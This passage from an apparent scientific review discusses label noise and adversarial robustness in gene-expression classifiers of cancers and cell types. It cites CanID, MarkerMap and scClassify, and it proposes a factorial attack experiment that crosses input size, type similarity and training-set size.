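*CanID* tests a classifier of childhood cancers that uses gene expression from tumour samples rather than single cells. It shuffled the labels of 5–50% of the training samples, with ten repeats at each level. Accuracy fell as more labels were shuffled but remained comparable to the original classifier's. *CanID* also cites two studies that compared recorded sex with sex-specific genes and found mismatched samples in 40–46% of published datasets, although the overall share of mismatched samples was low. *MarkerMap* replaced some training labels with random ones to test methods for choosing marker genes. Neither *CanID* nor *MarkerMap* attacked its models, so we don't know whether accuracy held up while the smallest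 change that could fool them shrank, as the noise explanation predicts.

### Varying two causes together

Changing one factor at a time can miss how strongly its effect depends on the others. In the two-type model, increasing the number of genes from 2,000 to 20,000 cuts ε* eightfold with 100 training cells but about threefold with 10,000. Halving the difference between the types cuts ε* 3.5-fold with 100 cells and 2.5-fold with 10,000. An experiment that used only a small training set would therefore overstate the separate effects of dimension and similarity.

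*scClassify* applies such a design to real blood cells, though it measures only accuracy. It varied the share of molecules captured together with how detailed the cell-type labels were. Accuracy for broad types stayed above 90% at 10% of the original capture rate, while similar accuracy for more detailed types required 50%. Measurement noise therefore did more harm when the types were more similar.

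An attack study could cross two input sizes, two levels of similarity and two training-set sizes, which makes eight conditions. Training from five starting points in each condition would give 40 networks. Networks as small as the one Fievet and colleagues built would train quickly, so most of the computing time would go into finding the smallest change that fools the network for each cell.
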